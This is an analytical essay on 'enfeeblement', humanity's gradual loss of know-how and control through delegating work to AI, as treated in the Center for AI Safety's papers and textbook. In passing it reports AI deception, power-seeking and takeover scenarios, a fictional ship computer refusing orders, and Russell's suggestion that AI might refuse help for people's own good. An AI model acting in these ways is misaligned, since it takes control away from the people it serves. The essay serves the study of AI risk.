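# Enfeeblement in the Center for AI Safety's account of catastrophic AI risk

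## The Center for AI Safety and the texts that name enfeeblement

The machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors use "enfeeblement" to describe one way humanity could lose control of its future to artificial intelligence (AI) without anyone taking that control by force. People hand tasks and decisions over to AI systems because the systems do the work faster and more cheaply. Few people then learn the old skills, since nobody needs them any longer. Eventually, people no longer understand how their civilization works, cannot run it without the machines, and have little practical say in where it goes. Enfeeblement can happen without the villain found in most stories of AI catastrophe, whether a terrorist with a dangerous tool or a machine with goals of its own, so it is harder to say at what point anything has gone wrong.

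Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI and publicly argues for taking them seriously. He holds a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, and is also known for creating GELU, a mathematical component of several leading neural networks, and MMLU, a standard test of what language models know. In 2023 the Center published a short statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Enfeeblement, which leaves people alive, appears instead in longer texts: a 2022 paper for AI researchers, a 2023 overview for the general public, and a textbook dated 2025.

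### Eight speculative hazards (2022)

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wrote *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* for people who build AI systems. Hendrycks signed the paper from Berkeley and Mantas Mazeika from the University of Illinois, neither as a member of the Center. They argued that researchers worried about existential risk from AI had no grounded way of talking about risk, so they borrowed one from the engineers who keep chemical plants and other dangerous installations safe.

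In the borrowed definitions, a hazard is "a source of danger with the potential to harm", and an existential risk is one that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do that, and so would any condition that people survive but never escape. Enfeeblement falls under the second case. Hendrycks and Mazeika also define a threat as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability. An AI system that set out to overpower people would be a threat, but enfeeblement would not, since nobody has to intend it.

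The definitions feed into a formula for the risk that a given hazard poses:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs are notional. They indicate that the factors interact, not that anyone has numbers to multiply. A chemical plant's owners can lower the risk of a leak by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), by building far from towns (exposure) or by giving the workers protective clothing (vulnerability). Hendrycks and Mazeika then divide the whole by a further term, the ability to cope with an accident or recover from it:

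Risk = (Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability) / Ability to cope

They add it because people who lose control of a strong AI system may have no ability to cope, which would put a zero in the denominator and make the risk grow without limit.

Enfeeblement fits this formula awkwardly. People who have forgotten how to run a power grid have lost the means of recovering from a blackout, but that loss is not itself a blackout. In the formula, enfeeblement therefore looks more like a reduction in the denominator than a hazard such as a toxic chemical. It makes every other hazard worse, including those unrelated to AI, which is a reason to take it seriously but also a reason to doubt that "hazard" is quite the right word for it.

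A second tool from the same paper runs into a similar difficulty. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability p, it has k nines of reliability, where

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so that 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. For ordinary risks there is some number of nines past which people can reasonably stop worrying. For existential risks there is no such number, because humanity cannot afford even one failure. Suppose (simplistically, as the two authors admit) that existential catastrophes arrive at random moments at a steady average rate. Then each extra nine makes the catastrophe ten times less likely and lets civilization last ten times as long on average. All this works well enough for a war or an engineered plague. But a slow loss of skill doesn't happen on any particular day. To give it a probability one would first have to decide when the loss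 had become permanent, and the paper's entry on enfeeblement offers no such marker.

That entry is the second of eight in a list of "speculative hazards and failure modes".

These eight entries are of three kinds. Weaponization is something people do with AI. Four entries concern faults in AI systems: a system may pursue a badly chosen objective to harmful lengths (proxy misspecification), show abilities or goals that its makers did not foresee (emergent functionality), mislead the people who oversee it (deception), or gather power because power helps with almost any goal (power-seeking behavior). The other three describe the condition of a society. Eroded epistemics means that disinformation or manipulative AI has made people reason less well. Value lock-in means that technology has made the values of one powerful group permanent or has trapped everyone in a bad arrangement. Enfeeblement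 means that people have delegated so many important functions to machines that they have lost know-how and can no longer govern themselves.

So the list mixes causes with outcomes. Weaponization could start a catastrophe. Enfeeblement, by contrast, is where a long series of earlier decisions ends up, and in the paper's appendix Hendrycks and Mazeika name the pressure behind those decisions: as the world speeds up, organizations may voluntarily cede control to AI systems "in order to keep up". (One version of the appendix adds a moral verdict, which rests on objective list theory, the view that things such as knowledge and achievement make a life go well whether or not anyone enjoys them.)

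The paper contains a fair defence of mixing causes and outcomes in one list. Hendrycks and Mazeika criticise the habit of tracing every accident back along a single chain to a "root cause". Complex systems have feedback loops, in which the same state can result from one thing and contribute to the next. A society that has lost skills, for example, will hand over still more work and so lose still more skills. On this view, it matters little whether enfeeblement is a cause or an outcome as long as it is recorded, and a flat list is a good way to ensure that.

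A flat list is much less useful for deciding what to do. The same paper also sorts risks by scope, into those of an individual AI system, those of the organization that operates it, and those of society and its institutions. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the societal level with an AI arms race and with incentives to build AI weapons. Enfeeblement seems to belong there too, but it is not among their examples. So in 2022 enfeeblement was a named risk on a list, but it was not yet part of any account of how the risks relate to each other.

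Hendrycks and Mazeika labelled enfeeblement "speculative", as they did all eight entries in their list. They described the eight as contributing to existential risk, and acknowledged that many people think existential risk from AI is improbable.

### Four sources of risk (2023)

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) for readers with no technical training, using illustrations and short invented stories. All three now signed as members of the Center. They presented four sources of risk instead of the eight hazards.

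Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to cause large-scale harm, for instance by designing a deadly pathogen. In an AI race, competition pushes firms or states to deploy unsafe AI or cede control to it, although this is in nobody's interest. Organizational risks are accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organizations that develop them. The risk from rogue AIs lies in the difficulty of controlling systems more intelligent than people. Hendrycks and colleagues assign each source a kind of cause: intentional for malicious use, environmental or structural for the AI race, accidental for organizational risks, and internal to the technology for rogue AIs. They cite an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for this division.

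Hendrycks and colleagues discuss enfeeblement in their chapter on the AI race, in section 3.2.2, "Automated Economy", which is in the half of the chapter on competition among companies. The section first covers the pressure on firms to replace employees with AI, then mass unemployment and the automation of AI research. Enfeeblement comes after these topics and gets one paragraph and a mention in the caption of a nearby illustration. For the claim that people might lose their incentives to learn, Hendrycks and colleagues cite *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

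Enfeeblement is not classed as an organizational risk, though it is easy to mistake it for one because organizations do much of the handing over. The chapter on organizational risks is about accidents, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately chose disasters that happened when competition was weak or absent: the loss of the Challenger space shuttle, the Chernobyl explosion, and the 1979 escape of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory, which killed at least 66 people. Their AI example is also an accident. Researchers at OpenAI were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text when they flipped the sign of the reward while cleaning up code. Overnight, the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text instead.

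The malfunction in that example was obvious to anyone who looked at the output the next morning. In the enfeeblement account, people can become enfeebled without any malfunction. They keep giving AI systems more to do because the systems do the jobs better than the people who used to do them, so an audit that catches errors like a flipped sign would find nothing to report.

The change from eight hazards to four sources rearranged all of the old entries. The matching below is approximate because some old entries ended up in more than one place.

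| Hazard in the 2022 list | Where its matter stands in the 2023 overview |
|---|---|
| Weaponization | Malicious use (bioterrorism) and AI race (autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare) |
| Enfeeblement | AI race, in the section on the automated economy |
| Eroded epistemics | Malicious use (persuasive AI and propaganda) |
| Proxy misspecification | Rogue AIs, as "proxy gaming" |
| Value lock-in | Malicious use (irreversible concentration of power) |
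| Emergent functionality | Organizational risks (accidents that follow from unforeseen abilities) |
| Deception | Rogue AIs, under the same name |
| Power-seeking behavior | Rogue AIs, as "power-seeking" |

After the move from the 2022 list to headings that name causes, faults of AI systems stayed prominent, and proxy gaming, power-seeking and deception each have a numbered section. Conditions of society became less prominent, because under such headings an outcome can appear only as the result of a cause. Enfeeblement, second on the 2022 list, became the last stage described in a section about companies replacing their workers.

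There is a case for placing enfeeblement under the AI race. Hendrycks and colleagues were looking for sources of risk "that warrant intervention", and people intervene on causes. Lawmakers can't ban enfeeblement itself, but they can regulate the competition that is supposed to produce it. Each of the four sources comes with its own set of proposals, so placing enfeeblement under the race also meant offering the race's remedies for it, such as regulation and international coordination.

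The paragraph on enfeeblement does not quite fit its chapter, which is about the AI race. In a race, firms automate because their rivals will ruin them otherwise, but Hendrycks and colleagues write that people may give up more and more functions to AI "out of convenience". A family that lets an AI system manage its money and plan its children's schooling has no competitor to beat and is only saving itself some bother. If convenience is enough to sustain the process, ending the AI race would slow the slide into dependence but might not stop it. A good part of the cause would then lie outside all four headings, because convenience involves no competition, malice, accident or rogue AI. The 2022 appendix, which describes organizations ceding control to keep up, fits the heading "AI race" better than the 2023 paragraph does.

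The new arrangement also made the idea easier to miss. Many readers will read only the executive summary, where Hendrycks and colleagues list mass unemployment and dependence on AI systems among the results of corporate competition but do not use the word "enfeeblement". Dependence is a milder notion. People in rich countries already cannot meet many of their needs without electricity, and hardly anyone calls that dependence a catastrophe. A reader of the summary would have little reason to suspect that Hendrycks and colleagues meant something worse.

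In a chapter near the end of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, on how the four sources of risk interact, Hendrycks and colleagues write that greatly accelerated automation could lead to "eroded human control and enfeeblement, an existential risk". This is a stronger claim than the one made a year earlier, in 2022, when enfeeblement was a speculative hazard that might contribute to existential risk. They now treat it as an existential risk in its own right but give no new evidence for the change in that passage. The difference is mainly that enfeeblement now appears alongside other existential dangers, such as global totalitarian rule. Hendrycks and colleagues present these dangers as magnified forms of existing problems, and in their view automation is already doing harm.

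Directly after its passage on enfeeblement, the overview states the view that, if an existential catastrophe does occur, the most likely reason will be that companies and states failed to cooperate and end their AI races. This covers military races as well as commercial ones, and a race could end in a war fought with autonomous weapons long before people had time to lose their skills. The overview therefore ranks these races as the most likely cause of catastrophe but leaves open how much of the danger comes from enfeeblement.

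The overview's next section, on evolutionary pressures, draws heavily on "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", a paper that Hendrycks published on his own in 2023. In that section, the replacement of workers and the surrender of control reappear as examples of a general trend in which AI systems spread because they are fitter than people. Because the overview places enfeeblement under the AI race, the discussion of it sits next to Hendrycks's most distinctive argument. Both assume that competition determines which AI systems get work to do, and that the people who supposedly choose them have much less freedom than they think.

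### The textbook (2025)

The third text, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, is far longer than the other two and has a single author, Hendrycks. He wrote it for advanced undergraduates and postgraduates. The CRC Press edition is dated 2025, and there is also a free open-access edition. The book has eight chapters and more than 500 pages, with long sections on machine learning, safety engineering, game theory, governance and theories of wellbeing.

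Chapter 1 largely repeats the overview. It has almost the same title ("Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks") and the same four sources of risk in the same order, and after a short new paragraph it reuses the overview's opening sentence almost unchanged. Enfeeblement also appears in the same place. The index lists "Human enfeeblement" (pages 22 to 23) under the automated economy (21 to 23), which is itself under the corporate AI race (20 to 23). Evolutionary pressures begin on page 23. As in 2023, the discussion moves from the loss of jobs to the loss of skills and control, and then to an explanation based on natural selection.

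The surrounding material is new, though, and Hendrycks could have used it to develop the idea of enfeeblement further. He "loosely" matches each of the four sources of risk with a later chapter that treats it in depth. Malicious use goes with governance, organizational risks with safety engineering, and rogue AIs with the safety of single AI systems. The AI race goes with the chapter on collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. That chapter covers the game theory of arms races and gives a formal treatment of evolution by natural selection. The book also discusses wellbeing as a collection of objective goods. On this kind of theory, a comfortable life without knowledge or achievement could count as a bad one.

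These tools would suit a proper account of enfeeblement, but the index entry for the term points to none of them. It lists only two pages, both in the informal first chapter. An index is only a rough guide, and related material does appear later under other names. Automation has entries at around page 390 and again in the 450s, and "autonomous economy" has entries at pages 401 and 459. In the overview, that phrase is the title of an invented story about people who lose the capacity to look after themselves. Still, power-seeking and deception, which are also introduced in the first chapter, each get a full technical treatment under their own section headings in chapter 3, while enfeeblement has no heading in the table of contents.

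The book's purpose may be part of the explanation. Hendrycks leaves out many present harms, including misinformation and reduced social connection, because he thinks other writers have covered them well. He wants to concentrate on new, large-scale and sometimes irreversible risks from advanced systems. Enfeeblement fits that description only in its final stage. In its early stages, office workers draft fewer of their own letters, which looks much like the present harms he left out.

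In the book's introduction, Hendrycks changes the wording slightly and calls the second source of risk "AI arms race dynamics". This name makes enfeeblement harder to find, since few people would look under it for an example such as a population that has forgotten how to run its own waterworks.

Later writers have tended to adopt the 2023 overview's causes of catastrophe but not enfeeblement, which is an outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyzes how AI could lead to extinction, collapse or permanent disempowerment, cites the overview for its broader account of where catastrophe might come from. It summarizes those sources as malicious use, competitive deployment, organizational failure and interactions among deployed systems. Enfeeblement is missing from this summary, as one would expect, because the summary lists causes. The closest outcome in the paper is "permanent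 human disempowerment", which is broader because it includes people who are conquered but keep all their skills.

The same analysis distinguishes the failure that starts a catastrophe from the way the failure spreads, the breakdown of whatever barrier should have contained it, and the loss of any realistic chance of recovery. This distinction suits enfeeblement better than the four sources do. Enfeeblement fits most naturally under the loss of recovery, which is close to where the 2022 risk formula would have put it.

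## What the authors mean by enfeeblement

In their 2022 paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika formally define hazard, exposure, vulnerability and threat, but the main text has only one sentence on enfeeblement. They write that it can occur if know-how erodes because people delegate a growing number of important functions to machines, and that humanity then loses the ability to govern itself and becomes completely dependent on machines.

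In the appendix to the same paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika describe something rather different. AI does more and more work faster and more cheaply, people become economically irrelevant, and those who have lost their jobs struggle to get back into industries that AI has partly automated. Hardly anyone has a reason to gain knowledge or skills. They say these trends could lead to enfeeblement, so here the word means the result of the trends, but they don't specify what that result is. They add, beginning with "furthermore", that people would have less control of the future, as if this were a separate harm.

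A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues expected a "gradual slide into dependence" rather than a violent coup, with people giving up one function after another. In this scenario, people lose the incentive to learn, their know-how, and their understanding of how civilization works. Humanity ends up completely dependent on AI systems and "no longer in effective control".

| Component | 2022 main text | 2022 appendix | 2023 overview |
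|---|---|---|---|
| Lost know-how | Know-how erodes through delegation | Not mentioned separately | People lose know-how and their understanding of civilization |
| Lost incentive to learn | Not mentioned | People have few incentives to gain knowledge or skills | The same, as a step towards enfeeblement |
| Dependence | Complete, on machines | Not mentioned, though people become economically irrelevant | Complete, on AI systems |
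| Lost control | Humanity cannot govern itself | People have less control of the future | Humanity is no longer in effective control |

### Causes and parts

The lost incentive to learn is best read as a cause of enfeeblement. If a girl sees no point in studying hydraulics, her town is not yet weaker, because the engineers at the waterworks still know their jobs. The harm comes later, if they retire and nobody can replace them. That may not happen, since people learn many things without being paid to. Millions of people still study chess, for example, although computers have long played it better than any human. "Few incentives" therefore has to mean more than a lack of wages.

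Enfeeblement is mainly a loss of know-how, and not only of technical skill. In "Autonomous Economy", the fictional story in the overview, people also lose their social skills and their ability to cooperate because AI companions never require them to compromise. Losing these abilities may matter more for self-government than losing engineering skills. A town can find a person or machine to mend its pumps, but its residents can't decide where to put the next one if they can't settle arguments among themselves.

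Dependence is harder to place because Hendrycks and colleagues bring it in both before and after the loss of skill. People first use AI because it is convenient, and eventually they cannot do without it. Only the later stage is dependence in the strict sense. A driver who follows the satnav every day but could still read a map is at the earlier stage.

People can also become dependent on AI without losing any skill. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI systems may make the world so complex that only more AI can cope with it. Their overview also describes the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading algorithms reacted to each other and a trillion dollars of stock value vanished in minutes. Human traders still knew how to trade, but they were too slow. A whole society might come to need AI for the same reason, even if its citizens were as capable as their grandparents. The 2022 appendix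 allows for something like this, since the organizations it describes cede control to keep up with an accelerating world. But it would be odd to call such people enfeebled, and the two definitions that mention eroded know-how don't cover them.

The remaining element, lost control, comes first in "Autonomous Economy", though it seems like the final result. Business moves too fast for people to follow, so they cede more and more decisions until AI systems run the whole economy. People stop learning and lose the ability to look after themselves only after this happens. If events happen in that order, lost skill can't have caused the loss of control, but it does prevent people from taking control back.

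None of the four components is enough on its own. Most people no longer know how to shoe a horse, and this does them no harm. A conquered nation loses control of its affairs, but its doctors and engineers keep their skills. The most defensible reading requires that people have lost both know-how and control, and that the two losses are connected. Handing over tasks must have led people to lose skills, and that loss must either have taken control away from them or be keeping them from regaining it.

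The authors don't always use the word this way. In the caption of an illustration, Hendrycks and colleagues write of "human enfeeblement and dependence on AIs for basic needs", as though these were two things. In the notes to a questionnaire for researchers in the 2022 paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika list "loss of autonomy and enfeeblement", which also suggests that the two are separate. In both places "enfeeblement" seems to mean only that people have become less capable. That is closer to ordinary English, but it is too weak for the authors' purposes. People who have become less capable can still change course if they notice in time, so enfeeblement could amount to an existential risk only in the wider sense, which includes losing control.

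### What comes from Stuart Russell

Hendrycks and Mazeika used the word "enfeeblement" in 2022 without citing a source. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues cited Russell's *Human Compatible*, but only for the idea that a lack of incentives can lead to enfeeblement.

Russell explained the step in 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, a podcast interview recorded after the book came out. He estimated that the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived spent about ten years each, or a trillion person-years in total, learning to be competent human beings. In his view, they had to learn because everything falls apart if nobody does. Grades, honours and Nobel prizes grew up around this need. Russell thinks that once machines meet the need, the whole culture of learning might decay very quickly unless people act to preserve it.

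He also argues that curiosity is not natural to human beings. Children who grow up in the wild, he says, may learn some survival skills, but they don't write poetry or try to learn physics, so scientific curiosity must be a product of thousands of years of culture. The example shows that learning depends on upbringing, but it is weak evidence that learning depends on necessity. Those children lacked language and human company, whereas the people he is worried about would have schools, libraries and each other, and would lack only the need for a job.

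Russell illustrates the result with "The Machine Stops", a 1909 story by E. M. Forster in which a machine looks after everyone. Nobody has a useful job, and people spend their time giving and listening to remote lectures, which Russell compares to online courses and podcasts. They have enough information but lack purposeful activity, and Russell describes the disaster mainly as a loss of purpose and autonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues share the concern about autonomy but say little about purpose, and they emphasize whether humanity can still control its future.

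The two accounts also differ on whether people keep control of AI systems. Robert Wiblin, who hosts the podcast, sums up Russell's worry in his introduction and points out that it assumes people can reliably control what AI systems do. On this version, people could become enfeebled by machines that obey every instruction. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe an enfeebled humanity as having lost effective control. The two accounts are compatible, because people who no longer know what to ask for may have little control even over machines that carry out every order. Wiblin asks how children who never expect to need a job will become sharp and informed enough to work out what they want AI systems to do.

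Russell argues that people do not want to become enfeebled in the long run, so a machine designed to satisfy their preferences would sometimes refuse to help, like a parent who stops tying a child's shoelaces. The overview does not discuss this answer at this point. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika made the related suggestion that research on making AI systems averse to power might lead those systems to keep people in charge.

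### Neighbouring dangers

Enfeeblement is distinct from mass unemployment, which the overview discusses in the same section. Hendrycks and colleagues begin their paragraph on enfeeblement by supposing that somebody has already provided for the unemployed. Even then, people may become enfeebled. People without work may come to depend on the owners of AI systems, who might be taxed or voted down, whereas enfeebled people, possibly including the owners, depend on the systems themselves. People can also become enfeebled while employed. An accountant could keep her job for thirty years by approving reports that an AI system wrote, and know less accountancy at the end than at the beginning.

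Enfeeblement and eroded epistemics, the damage that misinformation and manipulative AI do to people's reasoning, can each occur without the other. A country's engineers might run the power grid well but believe the lies they hear about their neighbours, while people who have been told nothing false might never have learned how the grid works. The two problems are harder to separate in politics, because a public needs both sound information and some understanding of its own institutions to make collective decisions.

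Of these dangers, value lock-in is the closest to enfeeblement. In value lock-in, one group's values become permanent or a whole society gets stuck in a bad arrangement. Enfeeblement does not require a powerful group, and an enfeebled society could contain as many different values as any other. But a society that wants to give up its AI systems and no longer can is stuck in a bad arrangement, so enfeeblement looks like an instance of lock-in. Hendrycks and Mazeika come close to saying this when they write that people who depended on a repressive regime would find it harder to overcome. The two concepts still differ in that lock-in is about which values or arrangements persist, while enfeeblement is about what people are able to do.

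Takeover by power-seeking AI differs from enfeeblement in how it happens. The overview's argument for this risk has three premises: people will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents; imperfectly controlled agents are probably easier to build than perfectly controlled ones, and still attractive to use; and some of these agents will deliberately seek power over humans. Enfeeblement doesn't require the third premise and may not require the second. Hendrycks and colleagues draw this contrast in an appendix of common questions, saying that the danger comes from humans ceding power to AI systems as well as from AI systems seizing it. One can lead to the other, as in "Autonomous Economy", where people hand over nearly everything and the AI systems then pursue selfish goals that nobody can stop.

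Gradual disempowerment, a later notion, closely resembles enfeeblement but has a different mechanism. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) also describes a slow loss of human influence without a coup. It calls people disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because they need people. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it, so firms have good reason to care what people want. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a similar reason to listen to them. If AI does the work instead, these reasons weaken, no matter how skilled the citizens are.

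Education would do much more to reduce enfeeblement than gradual disempowerment. If a government taught every adult to run a waterworks, a bank and a hospital, and kept their skills up to date, people would be far less enfeebled. But employers would still prefer AI systems that did the same jobs for less money, and people would still have little to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues also allow for a milder form of gradual disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of influence falls.

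The two accounts overlap. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to take over the work, so training can decline before AI is good enough to replace anyone. Enfeeblement involves the same loss of incentive to learn, but at a later stage. Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote in their 2022 appendix that people might become economically irrelevant, which is closer to gradual disempowerment than to the enfeeblement in their main text.

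### Hard cases

Both the 2022 paper and the 2023 overview compare enfeeblement to the 2008 animated film *WALL-E*. The SF Encyclopedia's entry on the film describes the inhabitants of its spaceship, the Axiom, as degenerate and entirely reliant on machines. The Axiom is a generation ship, so most of the people on board never had the skills that humanity has lost. This fits the definition of enfeeblement, which refers to humanity as a whole.

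The film is a less clear example of lost control. When someone finds a living plant, the ship is supposed to return to Earth, but the computer refuses, as the Hot Press magazine column *Rant in D Minor* recounts. The passengers clearly aren't in effective control then, but a computer that rejects its instructions is closer to a rogue AI than to the compliant systems in the overview's account of enfeeblement. Until the plant turns up, nobody on board has much reason to ask who is in charge. The ending also fits the comparison poorly, because the conflict with the computer shakes the passengers out of their sloth. Their recovery means the film shows enfeeblement without the permanence that would make it an existential catastrophe, though neither definition mentions permanence. The authors claim only that their scenario is "not unlike" the film.

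The definition does not count a city dweller who cannot farm as enfeebled. She would starve without farmers, but she depends on people who can grow food, so humanity has not lost that ability. However, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote of dependence on "machines", and modern farms can't feed a city without tractors and pumps. If dependence on machines were enough, most of the world would already be enfeebled. Modern farming falls outside the definition because people understand how to build and repair the machines it uses.

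The case gets harder if AI systems run all the farms and a few thousand enthusiasts keep the old methods alive. Humanity would still have the know-how, in a sense, but the enthusiasts could not feed eight billion people at short notice. Neither definition includes a threshold for how many people must keep a skill or how quickly they must be able to teach it to others. The authors also don't discuss whether written instructions would count. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that instructions might not be enough, since they mention that AI systems could hold large amounts of tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and rarely write down.

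Hendrycks and Mazeika's definition of enfeeblement excludes a population of excellent engineers, nurses and administrators who have no say in how they are governed. These people still have their know-how and have lost only the opportunity to use it in government. Their problem might be dictatorship, lock-in or gradual disempowerment. The overview's phrase "no longer in effective control" does fit them, so it should not be treated as the whole definition.

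The owner of an airline is the most difficult case. She can't fly a plane or repair an engine, and she would be helpless if all her staff left, but she is still in charge. If her mechanics do poor work, she can get a second opinion and hire others. She keeps control because she can pay other people who have the skills she lacks. If humanity depended in the same way on a staff made up entirely of AI systems, it could still ask one system to check another's work, but no human could settle a disagreement between them.

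Effective control over AI systems includes being able to change what they do and being able to stop them. If the systems were obedient, people could give them new orders at any time but might be unable to switch them off because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, people may by then lack the skills to do the work themselves. Being unable to stop everything at once can't be enough for enfeeblement, though, because most employers are in that position. An airline owner can't do without her pilots, but nobody concludes that she has lost control of the company.

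An airline's owner needs to know enough to tell good work from bad and to decide where the airline should fly. Hendrycks and colleagues never say how much a whole civilization would need to know to do the same. They speak of understanding "how civilization works", which is a demanding standard. Few people today understand the power grid or the banking system that well, and the rest rely on those who do.

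## How handing tasks to AI is said to end in lost skill

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue in two passages that cheap AI leads to lost know-how. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave enfeeblement six sentences in their 2022 appendix, and a year later Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar argument in about a page of section 3.2.2 of the overview. They don't number the steps in either passage, but the two together contain seven, and neither has all of them.

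| Step | Where it appears | Support in the texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI does more and more tasks faster and more cheaply than people | Both | An argument from the advantages of software over human workers |
| 2. Competition makes other firms follow | Both | An analogy with looms |
| 3. Activity becomes too fast and complex for people, so they hand over more | Both | A thought experiment about AI research, otherwise assertion |
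| 4. People who lose their jobs cannot return to their trades | 2022 only | Assertion |
| 5. Reasons to learn weaken | Both | Assertion, with a citation of Russell in 2023 |
| 6. Know-how disappears | Both | Assertion |
| 7. Going back becomes infeasible | 2023 only, mostly outside section 3.2.2 | Argument elsewhere in the overview |

The first few steps of the argument are better supported than the later ones. Hendrycks and colleagues base their claim that AI will take over more and more work on the nature of software. A human-level AI agent could by definition do whatever a person can, and it could also work around the clock, run in many copies at once and process information much faster. They quote the economist Wassily Leontief, who predicted in 1952 that machines would replace more and more workers. Most adults still work for a living more than seventy years later, so Hendrycks and colleagues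 add that advanced AI differs from earlier machines in being an agent as well as a tool. These arguments address what AI could do much more than what it would cost, and an AI system that could do a plumber's job would not put plumbers out of work if it cost twice their wage.

To illustrate the pressure on firms to adopt AI, the Center for AI Safety compares a company that refuses it to a clothing company that keeps its manual looms when its rivals have industrial ones. To illustrate how events could speed up, it imagines 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class AI research a hundred times faster than a person, and suggests that decades of progress might then take a few months. This is a reason to expect people to fall behind in AI research, but the Center asserts, without arguing, that the same would happen across society. In the 2023 version of the account, each task handed to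 AI also makes the next one harder to withhold, because AI adds to the complexity that people need AI to handle.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer very little argument after that. They write that people "might have few incentives" to learn, "potentially leading" to enfeeblement, and then begin the next sentence with "Having lost our know-how", as if the loss had already happened.

The argument has seven uncertain steps, so its conclusion is uncertain too. If, purely for illustration, each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all seven is about 21%. But the argument doesn't need every step. A trade can die out because its members retire and nobody replaces them, whether or not those who lost their jobs could have come back. Without the steps about pace and about returning to a trade, the chance is about 33%. Either figure would be alarming for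 a possible existential risk, so the number of steps doesn't refute the argument.

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) complained that writers on AI catastrophe rarely set out concrete steps, and sketched a pathway for gradual loss of control. Capable AI spreads through the economy and pushes people out of viable jobs until they cannot afford basic necessities. A government could prevent this by giving everyone a decent income, but that would not prevent the enfeeblement the overview describes, in which people stop learning even if they are provided for. The case for enfeeblement in particular therefore rests on the claims that people would stop learning and that know-how would then disappear, which are among the least argued for.

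### Work that remains for people

A standard argument in economics is that people can still have useful work when machines are better at every task. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 letters or answer 50 phone calls, while a clerk can write one letter or answer two calls. The AI system gives up two letters for every call it answers, while the clerk gives up only half a letter. The clerk therefore has a comparative advantage in phone calls, and an office with only one AI system does best to leave the clerk on the phone.

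The reply depends on AI time being scarce. If the office can rent a second system for $5 an hour, the clerk's two calls are worth only 20 cents, which is what the system would cost for the same work. The clerk still has a comparative advantage but can't earn a living from it.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI can do any human task, given enough computing power. Wages then converge to the cost of the computing needed to replicate a person's work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. The paper changes one assumption, allowing that essential physical tasks may need far more computing than others. Seeing, moving and handling things are easy for people but can take enormous amounts of computing, whereas mathematics is hard for people but takes little. If the essential physical tasks need enough computing,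 people keep doing them for a long time, or indefinitely if computing power has a limit.

This would preserve wages but do little to preserve know-how. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to take over nearly all intellectual labour first and physical labour only "eventually". People who carry the laundry in a hospital managed by AI systems would have jobs, possibly good ones, but they couldn't run the hospital.

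In several other economic models, people can also keep their jobs without being skilled at the work. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), people can earn more than an AI system that far exceeds them in every domain if they are better at coordination and that advantage is valuable enough. One of its worked examples has productive workers, who score 6 in each of two domains and 0.2 in coordination, and coordinators, who score 1 in each domain and 0.9 in coordination. The productive workers outnumber the coordinators ten to one. As AI improves, wages fall for both groups. The productive workers leave employment, while the coordinators, who are less skilled in both domains, keep their jobs by moving from human teams to AI teams.

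Wages can also mislead in the other direction. *The Turing Valley* (2024) considers a setup in which AI passes the problems it can't solve to people. Human labour loses value when AI learns to solve problems that people used to solve, but gains value when AI learns to solve problems that people would also have failed at, because they no longer waste effort on them. Pay can therefore rise while the range of problems that need a person shrinks. An economist might reasonably call that good for workers, but someone worried about enfeeblement would look at the range of problems.

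Comparative advantage may not decide who does a particular task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that AI may perform a step that would be cheaper by hand, because of the steps on either side of it. For example, a report might need research, a table and a summary, and a person might make better tables for less money. If AI does all three in one run, a person has to check only the final summary. If a person makes the table, someone has to check the research first, hand it over, and then restart the AI for the summary. When the neighbouring steps are suitable, people lose the table to AI no matter how large their advantage in making it, because that arrangement is the cheapest overall.

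*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) says the work left to people includes checking what AI produces, deciding what it should aim for and dealing with situations so new that nobody can assign probabilities. It calls people's advantage in the last of these "strictly provisional". Their role in checking may also be insecure, because it depends on experience, much of which comes from doing the work. If AI does everything junior auditors used to do, it is hard to see how people will gain the experience to become senior auditors.

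Hendrycks and colleagues also argue, in their appendix of common questions, that people and AI will not always do better together than AI alone. They see such teams as a temporary phenomenon and use chess as an example. Teams of humans and computers used to beat computers playing alone in "cyborg chess", but chess programs improved until the human partner arguably added nothing. Other fields may go the same way, in their view, and they point out that nobody would pit a person against a calculator at long division.

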